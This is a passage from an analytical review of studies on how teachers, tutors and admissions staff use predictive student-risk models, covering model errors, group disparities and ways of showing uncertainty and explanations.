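Galici, Fenu and Marras (2023), in *How Close are Predictive Models to Teachers in Detecting Learners at Risk?*, tested whether teachers could see in the records what the model missed. Galici's doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Algorithmic Performance in Machine Learning for Education* (2024), gives the details. The researchers asked 60 university lecturers to imagine that they had taught a flipped linear algebra course. Each lecturer saw charts for six real students and predicted whether each would pass. The charts showed time spent online, progress ahead of schedule, pauses during videos and results in voluntary quizzes, next to the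 averages for students who passed and for those who failed.

The researchers chose students based on how well a neural network had predicted their success. The results below are for students for whom the network made confident predictions.

| Network's prediction | Student's result | Lecturers who predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Passed | 42% |
| Pass | Failed | 40% |
| Fail | Passed | 17% to 44%, depending on the student |
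| Fail | Failed | 79% |

When the network had confidently predicted a pass, lecturers were about equally likely to predict failure for students who passed and students who failed. The charts therefore did not help them find a Student A. For one of these failing students, no lecturer predicted failure, and one wrote that the student seemed "to be working hard towards the end".

The lecturers did much better with students the network had confidently predicted would fail, and most could tell the real failures from the false alarms. If this held more widely, it would be worth asking teachers to review a tool's flags before acting on them, but asking them to review the same charts for unflagged students would achieve little.

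The evidence for this is thin because each row of the table covers only four students, and the lecturers had never met them. Many lecturers wanted to know how the student did in class, what grades they had earned before and whether anything had happened in their life. Earlier maths grades could have shown that the prediction for Student A was wrong.

The thesis concludes that teachers were more accurate overall than the network at detecting struggling students. The design can't support this, because the researchers picked four of every six students from those the network had got wrong, which fixed its score at 33%. The 2023 paper also reports that the lecturers' confidence matched their accuracy better than the network's did. According to Galici's detailed results, that was mostly true of students who passed. For failing students whom the network had missed, lecturers who were wrong were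 about as confident as those who were right.

### Asking the students

Students may know why a prediction about them was wrong. Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues (2020), in *Disproved predictions of at-risk students*, asked some Open University students about such errors. Two weeks before the first assignment was due, a model predicted whether students on 17 introductory science and technology courses would hand it in. The researchers kept only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.85.

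| Confident prediction | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will submit | 35,019 | 1,507 | 4.3% |
| Will not submit | 3,054 | 383 | 12.5% |

At this level, even a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong up to 15% of the time, so these error rates don't show a fault in the scores. But the model had confidently predicted a submission in 36% of the 4,178 cases in the table where students failed to submit.

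Hlosta and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors, and the clearest ones concerned what students did after the prediction. Of 212 students who were confidently predicted not to submit but were active online in the last week before the deadline, 164 submitted. On courses with a lot of online activity, 292 students who were confidently predicted to succeed almost stopped using the website that week, and 242 of them did not submit. A tutor couldn't have known this two weeks before the deadline, but could have seen it a week later because the university updates the predictions every week.

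The researchers interviewed 27 students for whom the model had made confident but wrong predictions, to learn why their behaviour had changed. Fourteen had submitted their assignment when the model predicted they wouldn't. Six of these had caught up at the last minute after problems such as a late student loan, illness or a broken computer. Five had worked mostly offline or from other materials, like the boy with the printed book, and four already knew enough to do the assignment.

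Some of these predictions were useful even though they counted as errors. A tutor had contacted two of the students, so the model may have been right about what would have happened without help. Another two were repeating a course they had failed. They handed in the first assignment but then failed again, so a tutor who acted on the warning would have been right to worry.

The other 13 had not submitted, although the model had confidently predicted that they would. Four had trouble with their student finance. The university removed one of them from the course on 12 December, and on 17 December the loan body wrote that it would pay the fees. Four had put off the course to concentrate on another one. One student decided that an assignment counting for 7% of the coursework mark wasn't worth the effort.

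According to Hlosta and colleagues, the model had no data on any of these causes. The university has since started adding information about student loans. The researchers interviewed only students the model was wrong about, so they can't say how many others had similar money problems and submitted anyway. It is therefore unclear how much the loan data will improve the predictions.

They also wrote advice for tutors on what the model tends to miss. For example, a flagged student may be working from printed material, and a student who seems to be doing well may be waiting for a loan or taking too many courses. This kind of disclosure doesn't require anyone to detect individual errors, and tutors can act on it, for instance by asking the group before the course starts who plans to study offline. The project did not test whether tutors who read the advice made better decisions.

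Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive learning analytics in online education*, warn that errors can discourage people from adopting such systems, and that researchers have made little effort to investigate these errors. Software developers don't always prioritize this either. Moodle's developers marked as "Won't Do" a proposal to help users of the learning platform report and investigate wrong predictions, titled *Provide tools to conduct forensics on analytics when prediction fails*.

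### Comparing errors between racial groups

Interviews can reveal causes that nobody had thought of, but they cover few students. An institution can also compare error rates between groups in its existing data. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, did this with a national dataset of 15,244 American students who had attended four-year colleges. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether a student would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. The models used 27 common predictors, such as school grades and family background. The main results leave out students with missing data.

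The models were right about 77% of the time on average. The table shows how the errors of one model, a random forest, differed between groups. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | All predictions that were wrong | Failure predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
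| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 24% | 63% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 25% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 24% | 66% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 27% | 53% |

In the study by Gándara and colleagues, the model was wrong about roughly a quarter of the students in every group, but the kind of error differed. Black and Hispanic students who graduated were more likely than White or Asian graduates to get a wrong prediction of failure. But the model was also much better at identifying Black and Hispanic students who would not graduate. The paper's conclusion that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students is therefore true only of those who graduated.

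The harm from these errors depends on how a college uses the predictions. If it uses them for admissions, it may turn away Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated. If it uses them to offer help, these students get support they don't need, while the model doesn't flag about two-thirds of the White students who won't graduate. Gándara and colleagues make a similar point about support, and add that staff must not treat minority students as likely failures.

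They recommend training staff about the bias, including its direction and the groups it affects. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) tell a wider audience that such models disproportionately predict failure for Black and Hispanic students who end up graduating. In these data, however, predictions of failure were right more often for Black students than for White students, partly because a smaller share of Black students graduated. Out of 1,000 Black students, the model predicted failure for about 402, of whom 296 did not graduate. Out of 1,000 White students, it predicted failure for about 185, of whom 99 did not graduate. An adviser who learns about the bias might take a flag on a Black student less seriously, which would be a mistake in these data.

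An adviser looking at a flag needs to know how often such flags are right. That is different from the share of graduates who were wrongly flagged, but the two are easy to confuse. Training on bias should therefore include both figures for the college's own tool. In Wisconsin, the scores understated White students' chances more than those of non-White students.

The comparison also casts doubt on a reassuring result from the six courses. Galici and colleagues found that gender and origin did not help to explain unknown unknowns, and saw this as good news for fairness. But their regression combined wrong passes and wrong fails. A similar analysis of all the errors in the American data would find little difference between racial groups, because the total error rates are so similar. (Gándara and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their errors include known unknowns.)

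Gándara and colleagues also tried four technical ways of reducing the disparities, but none removed them completely. Giving more weight in training to minority students who had graduated made little difference, which suggests that the shortage of such students in the data was not the main cause. Building a fairness requirement into the training worked better. One technique of this kind also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. The gain is surprisingly large, since such requirements usually reduce accuracy slightly, and it would need checking before a college relied on it.

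### What educators said about warnings

Galici and colleagues asked educators how they would react if a tool warned them about unknown unknowns. They emailed 1,721 people who had recently had a paper accepted at a major conference on educational technology, and 112 (6.5%) completed the questionnaire. Most were academics, about a quarter of them PhD students. Nearly half had led more than five courses, but 19.6% had never taught, even as an assistant. Because the respondents were researchers who know the field well and were interested enough to reply, their answers may differ from those of ordinary teachers.

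Respondents first saw a deliberately crude display that predicted only "pass" or "fail" for each student, without a confidence level. They rated six statements about it on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers then explained unknown unknowns and described an improved display, with alerts and explanations for students who might be unknown unknowns. Respondents rated the statements again, but five of the six had been reworded to compare how they would feel with how they felt before.

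| Subject of the statement | Disagreed at first | Answer after alerts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in using the predictions | 74% | 76.8% disagreed that they were less confident |
| Help in diagnosing students' difficulties | Fewer than for the others | 82.1% agreed that they felt more assisted |
| Trust in using the predictions in class | 73.2% | 78.6% disagreed that they trusted them less |
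| Success in using the predictions | 73.2% | 60.7% agreed that they felt more successful |
| Transparency of the predictions | 81.3% | 71.4% disagreed that they were less transparent |
| Relying on the predictions as much as on a colleague | 67.9% | 61.6% still disagreed |

Galici and colleagues conclude that the warnings increased trust, but the answers don't show this. The 78.6% are the 88 people who disagreed that they would trust the predictions less. There was no neutral option, so anyone whose trust stayed the same would also have to disagree, as would anyone who had no trust in the first display. At the start, 82 people had disagreed that they trusted the predictions, and only 24 people later agreed that they would trust them less. At least 58 people must therefore have distrusted the predictions at first and then disagreed that they would trust them less, and many of them may have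 gone on distrusting them just as much.

Only about a fifth of respondents said that learning about confident errors reduced their trust. This is useful to know because developers might fear that admitting to such errors would put most users off.

The statements about assistance and success are better evidence of improvement, because people had to agree that they felt more assisted, as 92 did, or more successful, as 68 did. Respondents answered only the statement about colleagues twice in the same form, and the number who disagreed with it fell from 76 to 69. One respondent would not fully trust the predictions but thought they could help show which students needed attention.

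The study had no control group, so it is unclear what caused even these changes. Everyone saw a poor display and then a better one, and people may prefer almost any improvement to a bare "pass" or "fail". The improved display also combined warnings with explanations. In their comments, respondents praised the added context and the chance to understand the reasoning, which suggests the explanations may have mattered more than the warnings. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving a random half of the respondents the explanations without the warnings.

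Respondents also weren't asked to make any decisions about students. Someone who feels more assisted may still leave Student A alone, or may contact so many students with alerts that there is no time for those with high risk scores. Even a real increase in trust would not have been clearly good, because a teacher who learns that a model is sometimes confidently wrong should trust some of its predictions less.

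To mark individual students as possible unknown unknowns, a tool would also need something like the second model that Galici and colleagues reject elsewhere in the same paper. Any detector that developers could build would make many mistakes. If one caught half of the 1,507 wrong predictions of submission at the Open University and also marked 10% of the 33,512 correct ones, tutors would get about 750 useful alerts and 3,350 needless ones. The respondents had no experience of alerts that were wrong four times out of five, and the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that seeing those mistakes would make them less willing to use the tool.

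## Showing probabilities, ranges and levels of certainty

A tool can show how uncertain each prediction is, even if it can't identify which of its high-confidence predictions are wrong. How much a teacher learns from this depends on the format. The table uses invented entries to show how a tool might display Leah and Tom, who both have a risk score of 0.30. The last three formats require the tool to estimate how far each score could be off, for example by comparing several models.

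| Format | Leah | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | Predicted to pass | Predicted to pass |
| Probability | 3 in 10 such students fail | 3 in 10 such students fail |
| Range | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Full distribution | One narrow peak at 0.30 | Two peaks, at 0.10 and 0.50 |
| Level of certainty | High | Low |

In the earlier example, a tutor should contact Leah straight away but make a quick check before contacting Tom. She needs one of the last three formats to see that Tom is the one to check. Several experiments have tested whether people use such information. Three relied wholly or partly on online workers, who guessed incomes, rents or applicants' chances. Only one of the research teams recruited teachers.

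### A score on its own

Lee and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, and the only one with real decisions. In 2022, admissions officers at a highly selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each shown with a score from 1 to 10 that estimated the applicant's chance of admission based on past decisions. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of their two similarly accurate models supplied the score. Officers didn't know which model it was and weren't warned that the other might give a different score. The experiment therefore shows how people use a score when its uncertainty is hidden, but can't show whether disclosure would change their reliance on it.

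The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that it made little difference which score officers saw. However, the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so the interval includes a relative increase of about a quarter. For 45% of them, the two scores were one step apart, a difference officers could reasonably ignore.

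The results for larger gaps are less reassuring than the paper suggests. Its breakdown by size of gap reverses the sign of the effect wherever the first model gave the higher score. For example, when that model's score was three steps higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower one, but the paper lists this as a negative effect. With the signs corrected, the admission rates across gaps of two to six steps are about 4.2% and 3.1%, with a margin of error on the difference of roughly 0.8 points either way. This is only a hint that officers responded to big differences, because the comparison wasn't planned in advance and the effect runs strongly in the other direction for gaps of five steps.

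The researchers didn't measure accuracy, since there is no correct list of applicants to admit. They also can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored small differences between scores. Officers had whole applications to read, including recommendation letters that the models didn't use.

Lee and colleagues summarise another study, in which child welfare hotline staff had information of their own and caught some errors without any disclosure. They were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. An adviser with forty flagged students is less able to catch errors, because she uses the scores to decide whose records to open. If a second model would have flagged a different student, she is unlikely to find out.

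### "Correct 7 times out of 10"

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the effect of showing people a probability with each prediction. They recruited 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were calibrated.

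The message changed reliance as intended. Participants who saw it chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%. Those who didn't see the message relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Participants' attitudes may not have changed as much as their choices. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes another study in which confidence levels had very little effect on trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy mattered more.

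Better-targeted reliance on the model didn't make participants' final answers more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they did worse than the model even on the cases where it was least sure. Suppose the model is right about 55 of 100 hard cases and a participant would get 50 right alone. If she sees that the model is unsure and goes with her own answers, she gets five fewer right than if she had followed the model. On the easy cases, participants and the model already agreed most of the time, so following the model more often could add little accuracy.

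The researchers also gave some participants a fact that the model lacked, the person's marital status, and told them so. This didn't noticeably help, but marital status had little predictive value, since adding it to the model raised accuracy only from 83% to 84%. The physics teacher who knows that a boy practises from a printed book has a much bigger advantage over the tool.

The payment rules also limited how useful a probability could be to participants. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for either kind of wrong answer, so the best choice was always the more likely answer. For a tutor, one kind of error is worse than the other, so a probability above her cut-off of 0.25 can change her decision even if she couldn't make a better prediction herself.

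Deciding when to salt roads before snow is a closer comparison, because salting can be worthwhile even if snow is unlikely, just as a phone call can be worthwhile even if a student will probably pass. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2006 experiment in which people made this decision. Participants made more money when the forecast included error bars, but adding explicit probabilities didn't help further.

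However, the wording that Zhang and colleagues used would suit a tutor badly. It would describe Leah's predicted pass as correct 7 times out of 10, which sounds reassuring, but a student with a risk score of 0.70 would get the same figure for a predicted fail. "3 in 10 such students fail" gives Leah's score in a form the tutor can compare directly with her cut-off. With either wording, the tutor still would not know to check Tom first.

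### Why a full distribution can persuade people

McGrath and colleagues tested full distributions with 190 people, half recruited online and half mainly students and researchers. Participants estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw a model's prediction for each and then revised their estimate. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a curve of possible rents, either a narrow bell, a wide bell, a lopsided curve or one with two humps. The researchers drew these curves themselves and gave them all the same average, which they marked as the prediction.

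On average, participants who saw any curve ended up $49 closer to the model's prediction than those who saw none. This happened even with the two-humped curve, which showed almost no chance that the marked prediction was right.

If the curves had worked as information about uncertainty, different curves would have led to quite different answers. Suppose a participant guesses $2,400, and her guesses are typically off by $250. The model predicts $3,000. If the two errors are independent and neither estimate is biased, she should move towards the model by the fraction

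w = s² / (s² + m²),

where s is her typical error and m is the model's. The narrow bell had a standard deviation of $80, so w is 0.91 and she should answer about $2,944. With the wide bell, at $250, w is 0.5 and she should answer $2,700. A two-humped curve might put the rent near either $2,760 or $3,240. Her own guess makes the lower figure much more likely, so she should end up near $2,760.

If she moves closer to $3,000 whatever the curve shows, she is giving the prediction more weight simply because it comes with a graph. The narrow bell produced the closest agreement, but mainly among the 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning, who were spread over five groups. The width of the curve made no clear difference among the other participants, who probably have more in common with most teachers.

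Some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable. In a practice round, participants learned that the model had missed three rents by $84, $40 and $510. They could have expected errors at least as large as the wide bell curve implied, and so found even that curve reassuring. Each participant also saw only one kind of curve, whereas a tutor's list would contain both narrow and wide ones. McGrath and colleagues measured only agreement, and the hypothetical apartments had no real rents, so the $49 could be an improvement or a mistake.

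In a later study of hospital-bed forecasts, people followed the model less when the display made uncertainty more prominent. A graph's effect evidently depends on its design and subject.

Tom's distribution also has two humps. If his tutor reacted to it like the participants in the rent experiment, she would accept the 0.30 more readily and might not call his old college, even though the two humps are a reason to call.

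Persuading people to follow a model can still improve their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* mentions a study in which people made more accurate decisions when a model appeared more confident than it was. This makes sense when the model is better than the person at almost everything. The people guessing incomes would have raised their accuracy from 65% to 75% by always following their model. But a tutor who sees exaggerated confidence loses information about which students to check.

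### Violin plots and question marks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, showed each of 77 online workers both certain and uncertain predictions from a model. The workers acted as graduate admissions officers. They had to use five facts about an applicant, such as grades and test scores, to predict the percentage of other applicants who had a lower chance of admission. They could use the model's prediction or enter their own.

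Participants saw some predictions alone, some with a violin plot and some with question marks. A violin plot shows a distribution as a symmetrical shape that is widest at the most likely values. The question marks showed roughly how uncertain a prediction was, with more marks for greater uncertainty. Of the three formats, they are the most similar to the labels "low", "medium" and "high", which the researchers didn't test. The researchers ran the experiment with 50 people and then repeated it with 27 others and different applicants. The table shows how often participants chose the model's prediction.

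| Model's uncertainty | Group | Prediction alone | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low | Second | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High | First | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High | Second | 38% | 44% | 30% |

People who rely on the model according to its certainty should choose its prediction more often when uncertainty is low than when it is high. With the prediction alone, this difference was 1 point in the first group and 18 in the second. It rose to 12 and 25 points with violin plots, and to 22 and 40 with question marks. The question marks, which are simple ordered symbols, did best in both groups, but the evidence is not conclusive because their advantage over violin plots was statistically significant only for low-uncertainty predictions in the first group and only for high-uncertainty predictions in the second.

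When the model's uncertainty was low, showing it in either form clearly increased use of the model, by about 10 to 14 percentage points. The paper overstates this effect by describing an increase from 35–40% to 60–65%. In its own results, participants already chose the model 56–59% of the time without any display of uncertainty. When uncertainty was high, the two displays together had no clear effect.

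As in the income experiment, reliance followed certainty more closely, but predictions didn't become significantly more accurate. This may be because the uncertain cases were unusual applicants, such as people with low grades but high test scores, who are hard for anyone to judge. Even for these applicants, participants' errors were 4.5 to 5 percentile points smaller when they had a model's prediction than when they had only the facts. Zhao and colleagues treat rejecting the model as the right choice in these cases, but participants who did so may often have replaced an uncertain prediction with a worse guess.

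Participants rated the model as more trustworthy and reliable with the violin plot than with the question marks, but the question marks did more to align their choices with the model's certainty. A college that asked staff which display they trusted more would probably choose the violin plot.

Both displays also made participants more confident in their own predictions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), by contrast, people were less confident in their decisions when they saw a display of uncertainty. Lower confidence would be useful to a tutor if it led her to look further. Explaining the uncertainty may not lower confidence, however. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such an explanation changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

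It is also risky to apply these results to teachers because the experiment screened out people who misread the displays. Before the admissions task, participants had to pass a quiz on telling high from low uncertainty in both displays, and 56 of the 162 people who started it failed and took no further part. A college can't exclude a third of its tutors, so it should expect more misreadings than the experiment found.

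### How teachers read a range

*Should We Communicate the Uncertainty of Educational Effects to Teachers?* (Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis, 2025) reports experiments with teachers, though not on predictions about students. In the first experiment, 495 teachers in England read about invented programmes to improve maths results. One description gave the average benefit as two extra months of progress. Some teachers also read that the benefit could range from one to three months, and others that it could range from zero to four. Other descriptions used percentiles or test scores, with matching ranges. The table gives teachers' average ratings across all three measures.

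| Range, in months | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 3.76 | 4.43 | 4.27 |
| 1 to 3 | 4.06 | 4.27 | 4.11 |
| 0 to 4 | 4.08 | 4.07 | 3.99 |

Teachers noticed the range, but doubling its width hardly changed how uncertain they thought the benefit was. Trust and perceived effectiveness fell further with the wider range, but the differences weren't statistically significant. So it is unclear whether these teachers distinguished between a little uncertainty and a lot, as a tutor must do to pick out Tom. Teachers found the descriptions about as easy to understand with a range as without one, so difficulty with the numbers doesn't seem to be the reason.

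A second experiment, with 500 teachers, compared the wide range with no range. Showing the range lowered trust in the estimate from 3.97 to 3.74, and trust in the people who wrote and published it from 4.28 to 4.01. Both effects are small, but the second is a problem for disclosure, because a tutor who thinks less of the office that sent Tom's range may also pay less attention to Leah's score.

The ranges lowered teachers' opinion of the programmes, while the curves in the rent experiment brought people's estimates closer to the model's. The wording may partly explain the difference. The sentence giving the range began with "However", so it read like an admission, whereas a curve can look like a sign of expertise. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

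Teachers also seem to have read the ranges pessimistically. The benefit could be two months higher or lower, yet they rated the programme as less effective. The same caution could be useful with risk scores. For a student with a score of 0.20 and a range from 0.05 to 0.35, a cautious teacher might focus on the 0.35 and look into the case. But she might decide that such a vague score isn't worth her time. Lortie-Forgues and colleagues measured opinions, not decisions, so their results can't show which reaction is more likely. They still recommend reporting uncertainty, because teachers who never see it expect research findings to be more certain than they are.

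### From a range to a decision to check

Words such as "low certainty" are shorter than a range but easier to misunderstand. Leah's label in the first table is "high" because the tool's estimate of her risk, about 0.30, has little uncertainty. A tutor could think it means that Leah is sure to pass. Lortie-Forgues and colleagues avoided such categories in their experiments because readers can't tell how far to adjust their expectations. For example, they describe an American rating system for educational research in which a study needs only 350 participants to be eligible for the top level, although the true effect could still differ considerably from the reported one. They also cite evidence that uncertainty lowers trust more when people express it in words than in numbers.

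A label would be clearer if it told the tutor what to do. With the cut-off of 0.25, the tool could compare each student's range with the cut-off:

- "Contact" if the whole range is above it, as for Leah.
- "Check first" if the range includes it, as for Tom and for the student with a score of 0.20.
- "No action suggested" if the whole range is below it.

Wisconsin calculated its "moderate" label in much the same way, but the name didn't make its meaning clear. These labels would be only as reliable as the ranges they are based on. They wouldn't help with Student A, because the model's range for that student could be both narrow and low.

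No experiment described here tested labels like these or measured whether uncertainty led people to check anything. The income guessers and the mock admissions officers could only choose between the model's answer and their own, and the rent estimators could only revise a number. The real admissions officers had plenty to check but weren't shown the model's uncertainty. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether disclosure would lead teachers to follow the advice from Kieser and colleagues to look more closely at a student whose predicted pass is uncertain. Researchers could test this by giving teachers a list of students with further records they can open, showing the ranges to a random half of the teachers, and tracking which students' records each teacher opens.

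Getting the range right also matters less when a teacher can change course later. *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, argues that when people can correct a bad action, the ability to correct it matters more than having had the right range. An Open University tutor gets new predictions every week, so if she wrongly decides not to step in with a student, she may have another chance a few days later. A range that is too narrow is much riskier for an adviser who gets only one list a term.

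## Explaining a prediction to a teacher

A tool can also show the reasons for a risk score, such as missed assignments or a long gap since the last login. These reasons explain why the score is high, but not how likely it is to be wrong. A teacher can easily confuse the two, because a score seems more likely to be right when the reasons for it seem good.

### True reasons for a wrong flag

Suppose the physics tool gives the boy who practises from a printed book a risk score of 0.60, when the average score is 0.05. A common method called SHAP divides the difference between a student's score and the average among the model's inputs. For this boy, the tool might show:

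- average risk: 0.05
- no online practice questions in three weeks: +0.40
- last login 16 days ago: +0.25
- good marks in earlier tests: −0.10

The boy practises every evening and is going to pass, even though the figures add up to 0.60 and every fact in the explanation is true. The explanation is also convincing, since pupils who stop practising often fail.

Now suppose a classmate has the same marks and the same activity on the platform, but isn't practising on paper either. The model has identical records for both pupils, so it gives them the same score for the same reasons. No explanation that a tool calculates only from the model and a pupil's records can show which of the two flags is the mistake.

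A list of reasons can also leave out the uncertainty that a range would show. For Tom, the list might include his grades and his transfer, but not the fact that the training data includes few students like him.

The reasons for a prediction can still help a teacher apply what she knows about her students. The physics teacher can see that the boy's high score comes almost entirely from his online activity, which she knows is misleading in his case. She can discount the flag on him and ask to see his classmate's exercise book. A lecturer who doesn't know either student has only the convincing list of reasons to go on.

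An explanation that seems strange to a teacher may be more useful than a convincing one. Student A is struggling with the flipped maths course, but the tool hasn't flagged them. Its explanation would be that spending little time on the videos *lowers* the risk. A teacher might find that odd and ask how the student is getting on, but she would see it only if the tool also explained its predictions for students it hadn't flagged.

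SHAP also describes how the model reached a score, not what would help the student. If the boy logged in more often on the teacher's advice, his risk score would fall but his chance of passing would stay the same.

### Judging praise with an AI's advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI. They recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to read messages praising a student for solving a maths problem and judge whether the praise was effective, meaning that it was specific and credited the student's effort rather than talent. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 messages in each of five versions of the task. One version had no AI. The other four showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with written reasons, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both reasons and highlighting.

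The researchers set the AI to judge 16 of every 20 messages correctly. The table lists the results for tutors first, then for online workers.

| Version | Correct judgements | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlights | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% |
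| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% |
| Verdict, highlights and written reasons | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% |

Tutors were right 71.2% of the time and online workers 74.7%, averaged over all five versions. In the four versions with AI advice, the averages were 71.6% and 75.5%. Anyone who followed the AI's advice every time would have been right 80% of the time.

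Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Highlights had no clear effect on either, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Among tutors, the two effects of written reasons partly cancelled out. When the verdict came with written reasons, tutors made about 0.8 fewer errors on the 16 messages the AI got right but about 0.4 more on the four it got wrong, a net reduction of less than half an error across the 20 messages.

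With the reasons shown, tutors' agreement with the AI rose by 5 percentage points when it was right and by 9 when it was wrong. For online workers, the rises were about 2 and 4 points. If the reasons had helped people evaluate the advice, agreement would have risen when the AI was right and fallen when it was wrong. The differences are small, and agreement had more room to rise on the messages the AI got wrong, but there is no sign that the reasons helped people notice its errors.

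When an AI is right four times out of five, agreeing with it more often can still raise accuracy. The benefit is less clear for the physics tool, because most of its flags are wrong. As in the earlier calculation, acting on more of those flags is worthwhile only if contacting the flagged students does enough good for the ones who need help.

The error rates also overstate how far the AI misled people. Without its advice, participants still got about half of the AI's wrong cases wrong, so only part of what the paper counts as over-reliance was due to the AI. For tutors, seeing the AI's verdict alone added about 14 percentage points to the error rate, and seeing written reasons as well added another 9. Without advice, people made far fewer errors on the messages the AI got right, which suggests that the same messages were hard for both. Some of those messages may not have had a clear answer,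 since the agreement score for the two experienced tutors who labelled the messages implies that they disagreed on roughly one in ten.

The errors don't seem to come from rushing. Excluding extreme times, participants took 6 to 7 seconds per message when they saw only the verdict and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw an explanation. They apparently read the explanations and found them persuasive.

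Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts who under-rely on AI. Tutors did reject more of the AI's correct verdicts than the online workers did, but they were no better at the task without AI, so their training gave them little reason to overrule it. As in the Greek grading experiment, participants knew nothing about the student that the AI didn't, so the results can't show what the physics teacher would do with reasons she can check against what she knows about the boy.

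The paper also summarises an earlier experiment on visual decisions, in which people were more likely to question an AI when its written and visual explanations conflicted. A similar conflict could lead a teacher to question a prediction, but the explanation for the boy's score doesn't contain one.

### Reasons that sound familiar

The AI in the praise experiment wrote its reasons in ordinary sentences. A student-success tool more often lists the inputs that affected the score, and some inputs are much easier to understand than others. Tang and Bosch compared three kinds, using models that predicted whether students would pass. The 179 participants were American college students, who saw plain-English descriptions such as these:

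- inputs designed by experts, such as how many of a student's test scores were above the class average
- inputs from Featuretools, a program that automatically combines tables of records, such as the highest running count of assignments handed in
- inputs from TSFRESH, a program that calculates statistics from sequences of events, such as how closely a student's average mouse clicks over successive groups of five actions followed a straight line

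Each model was right 70% to 75% of the time, so accuracy can't explain differences in trust. Participants first made their own prediction, then predicted again after seeing the model's prediction, after seeing which inputs mattered most, and finally after seeing a SHAP graph. Their median initial trust was 3.52 out of 5 with the experts' inputs and around 3 with the other inputs.

The paper reports how often participants accepted wrong predictions and rejected right ones. It describes 36 rounds, nine of them with wrong predictions, but the average counts for each kind of input add up to 12. The percentages below assume that three of those 12 predictions were wrong.

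| Source of inputs | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% | 73% |
| Featuretools | 80% | 78% | 66% |
| TSFRESH | 62% | 60% | 56% |

With the experts' inputs, participants accepted many more right predictions than with TSFRESH, but also many more wrong ones. They accepted wrong predictions almost as often with Featuretools as with the experts' inputs, so inputs can be persuasive even if no person designed them. Participants would have been 75% accurate if they had accepted every prediction, which is slightly better than they did with any of the three sets of inputs.

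Participants who accepted a wrong prediction may have reached the same conclusion on their own rather than deferred to the model. This can happen with familiar inputs, for instance when low test scores lead both the participant and the model to predict failure. Two other results fit this explanation. Participants who at first disagreed with the model switched to its prediction only 14% of the time with the experts' inputs, compared with 22% for Featuretools and 18% for TSFRESH. They also took longer over the experts' inputs, about 32 seconds compared with 23 to 25.

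If so, just telling people to be more sceptical of the model may not help much. They would need evidence from outside the model, like the boy's exercise book. Similarly, charts of online activity didn't help the 60 lecturers find a Student A.

Tang and Bosch can't show how much the SHAP graphs contributed, because every participant saw the same steps in the same order. Teachers might also react differently from students because they know more about what a missed test means. That knowledge could help them spot a misleading input, or make a convincing one more persuasive.

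### Explaining the method

A tool can also explain how its algorithm works in general, without giving reasons for a particular score. In *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing on Trust*, Williamson and Kizilcec (2021) tested this kind of explanation with Bayesian knowledge tracing, an algorithm that estimates the probability that a student has learned a topic. It updates the probability after each answer, allowing for lucky guesses and careless slips. In the version participants read about, the student moved on once the probability passed 95%. The researchers compared it with a much simpler rule that counts a topic as learned after three correct answers in a row.

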